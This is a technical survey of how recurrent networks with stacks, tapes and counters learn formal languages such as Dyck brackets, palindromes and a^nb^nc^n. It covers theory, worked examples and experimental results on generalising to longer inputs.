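# Neural networks with external memory on formal languages: what stack-RNNs, tape-RNNs and Neural Turing Machines learn, and where they fail on longer inputs

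## Formal languages, automata and the test of longer inputs

A neural network with external memory can write to and read from a separate store, such as a stack, a tape or a matrix with many rows. An ordinary recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps what it retains in its hidden state, a fixed-length list of numbers. An external memory can grow with the input while the number of trained weights stays the same. The idea dates from about 1990. Sun, Giles and colleagues (1993), in *The Neural Network Pushdown Automaton*, gave a full account of a network that learns to operate a stack. Interest revived when Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, attached a matrix to a network and Joulin and Mikolov (2015), in *Inferring Algorithmic Patterns with Stack-Augmented Recurrent Nets*, attached several stacks.

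Researchers test these networks on simple programming tasks, such as checking that brackets match, reversing or copying a string, and adding two numbers. A program that reverses ten symbols can also reverse ten thousand, and a network that has learned the rule from short strings should do the same. In practice, networks trained on short strings often fail on longer ones. Formal language theory helps because it identifies the least memory a machine needs for each task.

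### The Chomsky hierarchy

An alphabet is a finite set of symbols, and a string is a finite sequence of them. A formal language is a set of strings, usually infinite and with an exact rule for membership. For example, the set of all strings of 0s and 1s with an even number of 1s is a formal language. A machine recognises a language if it accepts every string in it and no others.

In 1956 the linguist Noam Chomsky sorted languages by the kind of grammar that generates them, and each class turned out to match a kind of machine. The machines all have a controller with a finite number of states, but they differ in the memory that the controller can access. The table uses the examples from *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022).

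| Level | Example language | Machine | Memory besides its states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Some 0s, then some 1s ($0^n1^m$) | Finite automaton | None |
| Context-free | Palindromes over 0 and 1 | Pushdown automaton | A stack, open only at the top |
| Context-sensitive | A word written twice ($ww$) | Linear bounded automaton | A tape limited by the length of the input |
| Recursively enumerable | Descriptions of Turing machines that halt | Turing machine | An unlimited tape |

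The classes nest, so every regular language is also context-free, and so on upwards.

A finite automaton with four states can recognize strings of any length in the language $0^n1^m$, with at least one of each symbol. The states are nothing read yet, reading 0s, reading 1s, and rule broken.

Five grammar rules generate all binary palindromes: $P$ can be empty, 0, 1, $0P0$ or $1P1$. For example, the steps $P \to 0P0 \to 01P10 \to 0110$ generate 0110. A finite automaton cannot check palindromes of every length, because halfway through a string of $2n$ symbols it would need a different state for each of the $2^n$ possible first halves, and for large enough $n$ this exceeds its number of states. A pushdown automaton can push the first half onto its stack, then pop one symbol for each symbol of the second half and compare the two. It has to guess where the middle is, so it must be nondeterministic,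 which means that it accepts if any sequence of guesses succeeds. A marker in the middle, as in 01#10, removes the need to guess. Languages that a pushdown automaton can recognize without guessing are called deterministic context-free, and Delétang and colleagues restrict their stack tasks to this class.

To recognise strings of the form $ww$, such as 011011, a machine must compare the fourth symbol with the first, which lies under two others on a stack. A linear bounded automaton can move its head back along the tape to read the first symbol. At the top of the hierarchy, a Turing machine can recognise descriptions of halting machines by simulating each one and accepting if the simulation stops, but it may run for ever on the other descriptions. Experiments on networks go only as far as the level below, the context-sensitive languages.

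Counters are a useful kind of memory that does not fit neatly into the Chomsky hierarchy. A counter holds a single number, which the controller can raise, lower and compare with zero. Two counters suffice for $a^nb^nc^n$, which is not context-free. One goes up on each *a* and down on each *b*, and the other goes up on each *b* and down on each *c*. Yet no fixed number of counters can check palindromes over two letters in real time, meaning with a fixed number of steps per symbol. The number of settings the counters can reach grows only polynomially with the input length, while the number of possible first halves doubles with each symbol added to the half.

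### Reversing and copying four symbols

A machine with one stack receives the string *abcd*. It pushes each symbol as it arrives, then reads blanks that signal it to produce output.

| Symbol read | Action | Stack afterwards, top first | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | push | a | |
| b | push | b a | |
| c | push | c b a | |
| d | push | d c b a | |
| blank | pop | c b a | d |
| blank | pop | b a | c |
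| blank | pop | a | b |
| blank | pop | empty | a |

A machine that pushes *abcd* onto a stack and then pops every symbol outputs the reversal, *dcba*, and the same two instructions reverse a string of any length. To copy the string, the machine must output *a* first, but *a* is at the bottom of the stack. The controller has to pop *d*, *c* and *b* to reach it, and can keep them only in its own states. Over a four-letter alphabet there are 256 strings of length four, so a controller with a few hundred states could copy them all, but there are about $10^{24}$ strings of length 40. A machine with a tape can write *abcd* into four cells, then move the head back to the first cell and read rightwards to copy the string, or read leftwards from the last cell to reverse it.

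Trained networks show the same split. In *Learning to Transduce with Unbounded Memory* (2015), Grefenstette, Hermann and colleagues used an LSTM, a recurrent network with gated cells that can hold a value over many steps, as the controller. They trained it on random strings of 8 to 64 symbols from a vocabulary of 128, then tested it on strings of 65 to 128 symbols. With a stack, it reversed every test string but copied none correctly. With a queue, which returns the oldest item first, it copied every test string but reversed none. Within the training lengths, the stack network still copied 89% of strings without a mistake, presumably because the LSTM's hidden state could make up for the wrong memory when the strings were short.

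### Brackets, recognition and transduction

Dyck-$n$ is the language of correctly nested strings over $n$ kinds of bracket. For example, ([]) belongs to Dyck-2 but ([)] does not. A machine can recognize Dyck-1 with only a counter for the open brackets. With two or more kinds, it must also store the kinds of the open brackets in order, so it needs a stack. It pushes each opening bracket, pops one at each closing bracket, and rejects the string if the two don't match.

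Dyck languages come up so often because Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger proved in 1959 that every context-free language can be obtained from a Dyck language by filtering it with a regular language and then relabelling or deleting symbols. Dyck languages are difficult because their nesting is unlimited. If Dyck-2 brackets can nest at most three deep, the stack can hold only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 different contents, and the language becomes regular.

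Experimenters can test a network on such a language through recognition, where it answers yes or no for each string, or transduction, where it turns an input string into an output string. Reversal is a transduction whose inputs and outputs can be any binary string. The set of all binary strings is a regular language, so only the mapping from input to output needs a stack. Delétang and colleagues chose transduction because training a recogniser requires examples of strings outside the language, and no general method produces a sufficient finite set of them.

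In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) object that the Chomsky hierarchy ranks recognisers, whereas scores on string-to-string tasks bear on an analogous hierarchy of functions, which theorists understand less well. Delétang and colleagues grant that theirs is a hierarchy of transduction tasks, but hold that the machines and memories involved are the same. The choice between transduction and recognition does change results. On Cycle Navigation, where the network follows moves around a ring of five positions, plain recurrent networks and LSTMs had perfect scores as transducers but reached only 93% as recognisers, which must also check that the string is well formed. Recognition also gives a network little to learn from, since each string yields one bit of feedback.

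Many experiments use a third format, in which the network predicts the next symbol. Joulin and Mikolov train on an unbroken stream of strings such as *aabbaaabbb* and score only the symbols that the rule determines. Once the first *b* appears, the rule determines how many more *b*s must follow. Delétang and colleagues point out a problem with scoring every symbol: the correct probabilities can depend on the string's length, so a network cannot match them unless it is told the length beforehand. For example, after an initial *a*, the next letter must be *a* in a palindrome of length two but can be either letter in one of length three.

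### A recurrent network and a memory it can learn to use

The simple recurrent network (RNN) is the usual controller and the usual baseline. At step $t$ it takes the current symbol as a vector $x_t$, with a 1 in that symbol's place and 0 elsewhere, and computes

$$h_t = \sigma(Ux_t + Rh_{t-1}), \qquad y_t = f(Vh_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the hidden state, and $\sigma$ maps each number into the range from 0 to 1, though other versions of the network use a different function. The function $f$, a softmax, turns the scores $Vh_t$ into probabilities for the output symbol. The weight matrices $U$, $R$ and $V$ are the same at every step, so the network accepts input of any length. Joulin and Mikolov's stack version adds a term to the formula for $h_t$ that feeds in the top of the stack.

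Backpropagation through time trains the network by unrolling the recurrence, so that a string of 30 symbols becomes a network of 30 layers with shared weights. The loss is higher when the network gives less probability to the correct outputs. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss, working back from the last layer to the first, and stochastic gradient descent then moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Joulin and Mikolov stop the backward pass after 50 steps. Each step back multiplies the gradient by another factor, so over many steps it tends to shrink toward zero or explode. LSTM cells were designed largely to prevent the shrinking.

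An exact stack breaks this procedure. Suppose the controller computes a number $z$ and pushes if $z > 0$, otherwise pops. Change a weight slightly, so that $z$ goes from 1.30 to 1.31, and the machine still pushes. The output is identical, so the loss is identical and the gradient is zero. At $z = 0$ the action flips, the loss jumps, and there is no gradient at all. Gradient descent therefore has nothing to follow, however wrong the push was. The remedy is to do a little of both. The controller gives push a weight $p$ and pop a weight $1-p$, and the new top of the stack is the mixture

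$$s_t[0] = p\,v + (1-p)\,s_{t-1}[1],$$

where $v$ is the new value and $s_{t-1}[1]$ the one just under the old top. With $p = 0.9$, $v = 1$ and 0.2 underneath, the new top is 0.92. Raising $p$ now raises the top at a rate of 0.8, and the chain rule can pass that on. The price is blur: an exact machine would have stored 1. Sun and colleagues made their stack continuous for the same reason, having rejected the neat alternative of coding a whole stack of bits as one binary fraction. A fraction is a continuous quantity, but a small step from 0.1000 to 0.0111 changes every symbol on the stack. In the memory matrix of Graves and colleagues, a read returns a weighted average of all the rows, in the hope that training will concentrate the weight on one.

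### Training short, testing long

To test length generalisation, experimenters train a network on strings up to a maximum length (the training range) and test it on longer ones. Their setups differ, so their figures are not directly comparable.

| Experiment | Training lengths | Test lengths | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joulin and Mikolov, counting tasks | $n$ below 20 | $n$ up to 60 | Every predictable symbol in the string |
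| Grefenstette and colleagues | 8–64 | 65–128 | The whole string; also the share before the first error |
| Delétang and colleagues | 1–40 | 41–500 | Each output symbol |
| Butoi and colleagues | 0–40 | 0–500 | The yes-or-no answer |

Joulin and Mikolov's test includes the training lengths, which make up about a third of the lengths tested, so a network that handled only those could still score about 33%. A plain RNN got 25% on $a^nb^n$. Delétang and colleagues used fifteen tasks. They drew new random strings throughout training and enlarged the stack or tape at test time so that the memory never ran out. They reported the best of ten random starts because they wanted to see whether an architecture could find the rule at all.

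A perfect score inside the training range is weak evidence that a network has learned the rule, since infinitely many languages agree on any finite set of strings. For example, the language of some 0s followed by some 1s matches the same language capped at 40 symbols on every string of up to 40 symbols. If the training range is very short, a network can memorise the answers. There are only 1,022 non-empty binary strings of fewer than ten symbols, and when Delétang and colleagues trained a stack network to reverse strings that short, it failed on longer ones. They suspect that it had built something like a lookup table.

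Memorising individual strings cannot fully explain what the networks learn. Grefenstette and colleagues had around $10^{135}$ possible training strings, so practically every test string was new, even at training lengths. Their four-layer LSTM copied 98% of new strings at those lengths and 1% of longer ones. It had learned a way of copying that works up to about 64 symbols but does not extend to longer strings. Hao, Merrill and colleagues (2018) found a smaller drop on nested brackets in *Context-Free Transductions with Neural Stacks*. LSTMs predicted every closing bracket correctly on strings of up to 20 symbols, and about 86% of them on strings of up to 110.

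*Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (Chen, Ma and Li, 2025) examines how long training strings must be for an ideal learner to identify a language. This learner sees every string up to some length, correctly labelled, has unlimited computing power and returns the simplest machine that fits. If a finite automaton with $c$ states defines the language, strings of length up to $2c-2$ are enough. For the four-state automaton for $0^n1^m$, that means all 127 strings of up to six symbols. The learner also eventually identifies any context-free language, a result that goes back to E. Mark Gold in 1967, but no computable function of the grammar's size bounds the length required, because no algorithm can decide whether two context-free grammars generate the same language. This is a worst case over all grammars, and quite short strings may be enough to identify a simple language like the palindromes.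 Still, no general formula gives a sufficient training length for tasks that need a stack, and gradient descent is much weaker than the ideal learner.

The way of scoring matters as much as the lengths. Per-symbol accuracy is the share of output positions that the network gets right:

$$A(x,y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|y|} \mathbb{1}[\hat{y}_i = y_i],$$

where $y$ is the correct output and $\hat{y}$ the network's. Delétang and colleagues average this over all test lengths and count a task as solved at 90% or more. Guessing earns 50% on binary outputs and 20% where there are five possible symbols, so a score of 55% on a binary task is close to nothing. A network that gets the first 40 symbols of a 400-symbol output right and guesses the other 360 would score exactly that.

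Whole-string accuracy counts an output as correct only if every symbol is right. Guessing therefore rarely succeeds, about one time in a thousand for ten binary symbols, and even small error rates lower the score sharply on long strings. If a network gets each symbol right 99% of the time, independently, it produces a faultless string of 100 symbols 37% of the time and one of 500 symbols less than 1% of the time. The second measure used by Grefenstette and colleagues, the share of the string produced before the first error, falls between per-symbol and whole-string accuracy. When copying longer strings, their four-layer LSTM scored 0.50 on this measure and 0.01 on whole-string accuracy. On average, the network got halfway through a string before its first mistake, which is far better than guessing among 128 possible symbols.

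The two accuracies are the same on about half of the fifteen tasks, where the output is a single symbol, but they differ on tasks with long outputs. An LSTM scored 99.3% per symbol on sorting strings of digits, which could mean one wrong digit in most of the long strings or many wrong digits in a few strings.

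## Networks without external memory: finite states and counters

How much a stack or tape adds to a network depends on how much the hidden state can already store. In theory the hidden state has no limit, because a single number can have any number of digits. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) used this in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets* to prove that a recurrent network with a fixed number of units and no external memory can compute anything a Turing machine can. Most of that power disappears when the numbers have limited precision and the network takes one step per symbol. Under these limits, simple RNNs act as finite automata, while LSTMs can also count.

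### A stack in the digits of one number

A Turing machine's tape is equivalent to two stacks, one holding the symbols to the left of the head and the other holding the rest. To move the head, the machine pops a symbol from one stack and pushes it onto the other. Researchers had known since the 1940s how to build a finite controller out of simple units, so Siegelmann and Sontag mainly needed a way to keep two stacks in a hidden state.

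They store each stack of bits in one unit, as a fraction written in base 4. The top of the stack is the first digit after the point. A stored 0 becomes the digit 1, a stored 1 becomes the digit 3, and an empty stack is the number 0. Let $q$ be the fraction, $b$ the bit to push or pop, and $\text{clip}(x)$ a function that returns 0 for negative $x$, 1 for $x$ above 1, and $x$ itself in between. Then

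$$\text{push: } q \to \tfrac{1}{4}q + \tfrac{1}{2}b + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{pop: } q \to 4q - 2b - 1, \qquad \text{top} = \text{clip}(4q - 2).$$

| Operation | Stack afterwards, top first | $q$ in base 4 | $q$ | Top, as read by the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| push 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 1 |
| push 0 | 0 1 | 0.13 | 0.4375 | 0 |
| push 1 | 1 0 1 | 0.313 | 0.859375 | 1 |
| pop | 0 1 | 0.13 | 0.4375 | 0 |

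The top symbol can be read because the digits 0 and 2 never occur. A non-empty stack with 0 on top has a fraction below 1/2, and a stack with 1 on top has a fraction of at least 3/4, so $\text{clip}(4q-2)$ is exactly 0 or 1 at any stack depth. An ordinary binary fraction leaves no such gap between the two cases, which is why Sun and colleagues rejected it for their stack.

The controller must also choose between operations. The obvious way is to multiply each possible result by a switch, and Jordan Pollack, who had designed an earlier universal network, conjectured that such products were necessary. Siegelmann and Sontag showed that sums are enough. If a switch $c$ is 1 for "pop" and 0 for "leave alone", and $b$ is the bit on top, the update is

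$$q \to \text{clip}\big(\text{clip}(4q - 2b + 3c - 4) + \text{clip}(q - c)\big).$$

When $c = 1$, the first term is the popped stack and the second is 0. When $c = 0$, the first term is 0 and the second is the old stack. A network of 1,058 units built this way can run any program, taking about four steps for each step of the Turing machine. Later work still uses the encoding. For example, *A PyTorch Library of Turing-Complete Neural Networks* (2026) applies it to balanced brackets, with the unread input on one stack and the unmatched opening brackets on the other.

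The proof depends on unlimited precision. Each bit on the stack takes two binary digits of the fraction, so a stack of 1,000 bits needs about 2,000 digits. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018) estimate in *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* that a network with 32-bit numbers, a common format on graphics processors, could push roughly 15 zeros before running out of precision.

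The proof also depends on unlimited time, since the network must keep running after its input ends for as long as the Turing machine would. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) points out that the theorem's "linear time" is linear in the Turing machine's running time, which may be far longer than the input. A network in ordinary use gets one step per symbol. Weiss and colleagues add that gradient descent is unlikely to find weights that work together as precisely as the proof requires.

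### What limited precision leaves

If a hidden state consists of $k$ numbers with $b$ bits each, it can take at most $2^{kb}$ values, so the network is strictly speaking a finite automaton. *On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, conversely, every finite automaton has a simple RNN that recognises the same language, with one unit for each pair of a state and a symbol. For the four-state automaton for $0^n1^m$, this construction uses eight units.

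Taken literally, the first half of this argument implies that every computer is a finite automaton, which is true but not very useful. A 32-bit floating-point number represents every whole number up to $2^{24}$, about 16.8 million, exactly, so it can serve as a counter on any string that an experimenter is likely to try. Used as a stack, it is full after about 15 symbols, because a stack of $n$ bits takes $n$ bits of memory, while a count up to $n$ takes only about $\log_2 n$.

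In *Sequential Neural Networks as Automata*, Merrill (2019) lets each unit use a number of bits proportional to $\log n$ on a string of length $n$, and the network takes one step per symbol. Merrill then multiplies all the weights by a number $N$ and lets $N$ grow without limit. In the limit, a tanh unit outputs only −1 or 1, and the network becomes a discrete machine. A simple RNN with $k$ tanh units then has at most $2^k$ hidden states, however long the string, and Merrill proves that such networks recognise exactly the regular languages.

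The same holds for the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that many practitioners treat as a lighter substitute for the LSTM. Its update is an average,

$$h_t = z_t\,h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t)\,u_t,$$

where the gate $z_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and the new value $u_t$ between −1 and 1. The hidden state can never leave that range, so it cannot hold a growing count.

Bounded units might still count together, with each unit representing one binary digit, positive for 1 and negative for 0. Weiss and colleagues prove that a simple RNN cannot do this if the count has to go up on one symbol and down on another. From a count of 1 (001), the "up" symbol must produce 010 and the "down" symbol 000, so the middle unit needs a larger input on "up" than on "down". From a count of 3 (011), "up" must produce 100 and "down" 010, so the middle unit needs a smaller input on "up". But in a simple RNN each symbol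 adds a fixed amount to a unit's input, whatever the hidden state, so the difference between the two symbols cannot change sign.

Merrill's limit removes all intermediate values, so it excludes some strategies that real networks can use. For example, a tanh unit can count in tiny steps near zero, where the function is almost linear. Weiss and colleagues expect such a counter to fail soon after the count passes the range covered in training. Merrill did find trained networks that used strategies outside the theory, though adding noise during training seemed to make those strategies harder to learn.

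### Counting with an LSTM cell

The LSTM has a second set of numbers besides its hidden state, the cell state $c_t$. Three gates control it, each with its own weights:

$$f_t = \sigma(W^f x_t + U^f h_{t-1} + b^f), \quad i_t = \sigma(W^i x_t + U^i h_{t-1} + b^i), \quad o_t = \sigma(W^o x_t + U^o h_{t-1} + b^o).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$, which lies between 0 and 1. The network also proposes a new value $\tilde c_t$ between −1 and 1. It works this out in the same way as a gate, with a fourth set of weights, but uses tanh in place of $\sigma$. It then computes

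$$c_t = f_t\,c_{t-1} + i_t\,\tilde c_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell value to keep, and the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the proposed value $\tilde c_t$ to add. The gates are independent, so both can be 1, and then the cell adds the two values instead of averaging them. If $\tilde c_t$ is 1 on every *a* and −1 on every *b*, the cell works as a counter. It keeps its value when $f_t = 1$ and $i_t = 0$, and resets to 0 when both gates are 0. Weiss and colleagues note that tying the gates so that $i_t = 1 - f_t$, as some LSTM variants do, prevents a single cell from counting without limit.

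To recognise $a^nb^n$, the network needs one cell that counts and other units that record whether it has reached the *b*s. It processes the string *aaabbb* as follows:

| Symbol | Phase | Change | Cell afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | *a*s | +1 | 1 |
| a | *a*s | +1 | 2 |
| a | *a*s | +1 | 3 |
| b | *b*s | −1 | 2 |
| b | *b*s | −1 | 1 |
| b | *b*s | −1 | 0 |

The network accepts if it ends in the *b* phase with the cell at 0. It rejects *aabbb*, which ends at −1, and an *a* after a *b* moves it permanently into a rejecting state. The output $\tanh(c_t)$ is 0 at a count of 0 and 0.76 at a count of 1, so the end of the count is easy to detect. At counts of 50 and 51 the output is practically 1, so the network, like a counter machine, can compare the cell with zero but cannot read its value.

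A simple RNN can also count if its units use the rectified linear function (ReLU), $\max(0, x)$, instead of tanh, because ReLU outputs have no upper limit. Such networks are hard to train.

*A Formal Hierarchy of RNN Architectures* (Merrill, Weiss and colleagues, 2020) ranks recurrent networks by how the number of distinct configurations grows with string length. The theory again concerns networks whose gates and squashing functions take their extreme values.

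| Configurations after $n$ symbols | Memory in bits | Networks | What the memory can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Simple RNN with tanh, GRU | Keep a finite state |
| Polynomial in $n$ | Proportional to $\log n$ | LSTM, QRNN | Count |
| Exponential in $n$ | Proportional to $n$ | RNN with a stack | Keep a whole string |

The QRNN (quasi-recurrent neural network) is a faster relative of the LSTM whose gates depend only on the last few input symbols. It can count, but its updates cannot depend on the count. Merrill and colleagues illustrate this limit with strings that begin with $a^nb^n$ and then continue in any way. When the count reaches zero, an LSTM can record this in another cell before the rest of the string changes the count. A one-layer QRNN cannot, and no classifier applied to its final state can recover the lost information.

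### Learned counters drift

Gradient descent does find these counters. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber reported that LSTMs had learned $a^nb^nc^n$, to their knowledge the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language. *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters* (2002), by Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, reports how well LSTMs generalised to longer strings on the same task. The networks had two cells and were trained only on correct strings. A string counted only if the network predicted every next symbol correctly. Networks trained on $n$ from 1 to 10 handled every $n$ up to 28 on average, and the best reached 52. With $n$ up to 40 in training, generalisation was perfect up to the largest $n$ tested, 500 (a string of 1,500 symbols).

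Gers and colleagues also trained the same architecture with an extended Kalman filter, which bases each weight change on the whole history of training, not only the latest error. With $n$ up to 10 in training, the networks reached $n = 434$ on average under one setting, compared with 28 for gradient descent. Under another setting, one network was correct for every $n$ up to 10,000. Two cells can therefore generalize much further than they did when trained with gradient descent.

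The network learned to use its two cells as the two counters that $a^nb^nc^n$ needs, but each cell counted up in slightly smaller steps than it counted down. The network can therefore detect the end of a count, because the cell is above zero just before the last symbol and below zero after it. The mismatch also limits how large $n$ can be. With steps of 1.00 up and 1.01 down, the cell is at $1.01 - 0.01n$ one symbol before the end, which is positive only when $n$ is at most 100.

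Weiss and colleagues compared LSTMs and GRUs with ten units each. They trained both on $a^nb^n$ with $n$ up to 100 and on $a^nb^nc^n$ with $n$ up to 50.

| Language | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| $a^nb^n$ | Correct up to $n = 256$, then accepts $a^nb^{n+1}$ instead | Also accepts $a^nb^{n+1}$ once $n$ exceeds 38 |
| $a^nb^nc^n$ | Correct up to $n = 100$, then also accepts $a^nb^{n+1}c^n$ | Already accepts $a^9b^{10}c^{12}$ |

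The GRU made its first errors inside the training range, as expected of a network that has to keep the count between −1 and 1. In plots of the LSTM, one cell rose and fell on $a^nb^n$, and two cells did so on $a^nb^nc^n$. The counts were slightly off because the gates did not quite reach 0 or 1. If a cell goes up by 0.99 and down by 0.98, it has a small error on every symbol, and the errors add up.

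El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, tested how well such counters work on longer strings. They trained single-cell networks on Dyck-1 strings of 2 to 50 symbols to decide after each symbol whether all the brackets so far were closed. Ten LSTMs got nearly every string of 52 to 100 symbols right. None of them got any 1,000-symbol strings right, and their first mistake came on average at about symbol 917, compared with about 473 for GRUs. The ReLU networks were inconsistent. Several failed even at 100 symbols, but one got 4% of the 1,000-symbol strings right, and no other network got any of them right.

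On strings of 500 opening brackets followed by 500 closing ones, most of the LSTMs failed shortly before the end, which means the count reached zero too soon. A forget gate slightly below 1 would cause this. If the steps are exactly 1 and −1 but $f_t$ is 0.999, then with 20 opening brackets the cell reaches zero after 19.6 closing ones, which rounds to the right answer. With 100 opening brackets it reaches zero after 91. The shortfall for $n$ opening brackets is roughly $(1 - f)n^2$. Keeping it below half a step requires $1 - f$ below 0.0008 at $n = 25$, the deepest nesting possible in the training strings, and below 0.000002 at $n = 500$. The training strings don't require that extra precision, and training for longer helped little because the loss fell more and more slowly.

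A single linear cell without gates is easier to analyse. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, study one with the update $h_t = Uh_{t-1} + a$ on an opening bracket and $h_t = Uh_{t-1} + b$ on a closing one. The cell should be at zero exactly when the string has equally many of each, in any order. They prove that this happens if and only if $U = 1$ and $a = -b \neq 0$. These conditions are necessary because the strings `()` and `)(` must both end at zero, which requires $b + Ua = 0$ and $a + Ub = 0$. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives $b - a = U(b - a)$, so either $U = 1$, and then $a = -b$, or $a = b$. If $a = b$, the cell also returns to zero after `((`, which it must not do.

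The cells count correctly only with one value of $U$ and one ratio of $a$ to $b$, and the trained cells had neither. Cells trained on strings of 8 symbols to tell whether a count was positive, zero or negative were 100% correct on the training strings, 94% on strings of 20 symbols and 86% on strings of 50. The weights came closer to the required values when the training strings were longer.

El-Naggar, Ryzhikov and colleagues (2023), in *Formal and Empirical Studies of Counting Behaviour in ReLU RNNs*, found a similar pattern for a single ReLU cell, which counts exactly under the same two conditions plus $a > 0$. Cells with the exact weights counted correctly on very long strings, but no trained cell had them. In the most common training setups, those weights are not at a minimum of the loss function, so gradient descent would tend to move a cell away from them.

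### Why counters cannot replace a stack

Even an exact counter would not be enough for reversal or Dyck-2. A Dyck-2 recognizer with one counter for round brackets and one for square brackets rejects (] but wrongly accepts ([)], because both counters return to zero.

No cleverer use of counters works either, as long as the machine takes one step per symbol. Weiss and colleagues prove this for palindromes with a marker in the middle. A machine with $|Q|$ states and $k$ counters, each of which moves by at most 1 per symbol or resets to zero, can be in at most

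$$|Q|\,(2n+1)^k$$

different configurations after $n$ symbols, because each counter lies somewhere between $-n$ and $n$. The $2^n$ strings of $n$ letters eventually outnumber these configurations, so for some $n$ two different strings $u$ and $v$ must lead to the same one. From that point on the machine cannot treat them differently. If it accepts $u$, the marker and then $u$ reversed, as it should, it also accepts $v$, the marker and then $u$ reversed, which is not a palindrome.

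The same argument covers Dyck-2. Let $u$ and $v$ be two different sequences of opening brackets, and follow both with the closing brackets that match $u$. For string reversal, the machine would have to produce two different outputs from the same configuration.

With unlimited steps, a machine with two counters can do anything a Turing machine can. It can store a whole stack as one large number and double it by repeated addition. An LSTM takes only one step per input symbol, so it cannot do the repeated addition, and it cannot double a cell in a single step either. Merrill and colleagues show that a cell grows at most linearly with the length of the string, even when the gates take intermediate values, so it cannot store a binary string as the integer it represents. The only other way to fit the string into one cell is to encode it as a fraction, as in Siegelmann and Sontag's stack, but longer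 strings need finer fractions, which eventually exceed the available precision.

The experiments agree with the theory that LSTMs do not master nested brackets. *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) describes LSTMs trained to predict closing brackets in strings with two kinds of bracket. The networks did more than memorise the training strings, and learned to separate relevant from irrelevant symbols. But they generalised poorly, and the memory they needed grew exponentially with the length and nesting depth of the strings, whereas an exact stack would need very little. Later experiments found that networks with a stack can learn Dyck-2.

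The counting argument does not show how soon an LSTM must fail, though. A machine with 100 states and 10 counters has enough configurations to distinguish all strings of up to 79 letters, but not 80. With 100 counters the limit is above 1,100 letters. An LSTM with a few hundred cells could also give each open bracket its own cell, and so handle nesting many levels deep without counting. When a network of that size fails on strings of a hundred or so symbols, it fails because gradient descent has found a solution that fits the training lengths but not longer ones, not because it lacks memory.

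## The stack

A pushdown automaton needs only a few rules to reverse a string or match several kinds of bracket, however long the input. A network with a stack could carry out the same rules if its pushes and pops were exact. Since 1990, researchers have studied whether training by gradient descent produces those rules when the pushes and pops are soft.

### The neural pushdown automaton

Das, Giles and Sun (1992), in *Learning Context-free Grammars*, trained a recurrent network with a stack, which they called the neural network pushdown automaton, on grammatical and ungrammatical strings. The network had to learn both its state transitions and its stack actions from only a yes-or-no label at the end of each string. An earlier network with a memory tape had an easier task, because its trainers supplied the right action at every step.

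The controller takes its previous state, the current symbol and a reading of the top of the stack, and produces a new state and an action. The rules of a pushdown automaton depend on combinations of inputs, such as a closing square bracket arriving while an opening square bracket is on top. In a simple RNN each input contributes separately, so the designers used higher-order weights, which multiply inputs together, with one weight for each combination of units. According to Sun and colleagues, the 1992 experiments showed that third-order weights worked better than first- or second-order ones.

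Each symbol on the stack has a continuous length, so the stack can change by small amounts. The training error depends on the controller's final state and the length of stack left at the end of the string. After training, Sun and colleagues rounded the network and its stack into an ordinary discrete pushdown automaton. The automata they extracted for balanced brackets, $1^n0^n$ and palindromes with a deterministic grammar were correct for strings of any length, though the palindromes needed a modified version of the network. This result applies to the extracted automata rather than the trained networks, and all three languages are small and deterministic.

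### The Stack-RNN

Joulin and Mikolov took up the stack again with a simpler network. Their controller is the simple RNN, and several stacks of plain numbers run alongside it. For each stack the controller turns its hidden state into two action probabilities,

$$a_t = \text{softmax}(Ah_t),$$

one for push and one for pop, which add up to 1. It also computes a value to push, $\sigma(Dh_t)$, between 0 and 1. With position 0 as the top, the stack becomes

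$$s_t[0] = a_t[\text{push}]\,\sigma(Dh_t) + a_t[\text{pop}]\,s_{t-1}[1],$$

$$s_t[i] = a_t[\text{push}]\,s_{t-1}[i-1] + a_t[\text{pop}]\,s_{t-1}[i+1] \quad \text{for } i > 0.$$

The network computes two versions of the whole stack, one as it would be after a push and one as it would be after a pop, and averages them cell by cell. Empty cells hold −1, so the controller can tell an empty stack from a stored 0.

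Suppose the stack holds 0, 1, 0 from the top down. The controller first pushes a 0 with probability 0.9 and pops with probability 0.1, then pops with probability 0.9 and pushes another 0 with probability 0.1. An exact push followed by an exact pop would restore the original stack.

| Position | Before | After the push | After the pop | After an exact push and pop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (top) | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
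| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.09 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | −0.1 | −0.82 | −1 |

After a single push and pop, the stored 1 has dropped to 0.73, and the empty cell below the stack has started to look like a filled one. Trained controllers put more probability on one action than this, but the mixing works the same way.

The top $k$ cells then go back to the controller as an extra input:

$$h_t = \sigma(Ux_t + Rh_{t-1} + Ps^k_{t-1}).$$

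Joulin and Mikolov set $k = 2$. On the small symbolic tasks they also set $R = 0$, so the hidden state does not depend directly on its previous value. The network must then keep everything it remembers in the stacks, including whether it is reading *a*s or *b*s. An optional third action, no-op, leaves the stack unchanged. Delétang and colleagues later tested a network with this kind of stack on their fifteen tasks.

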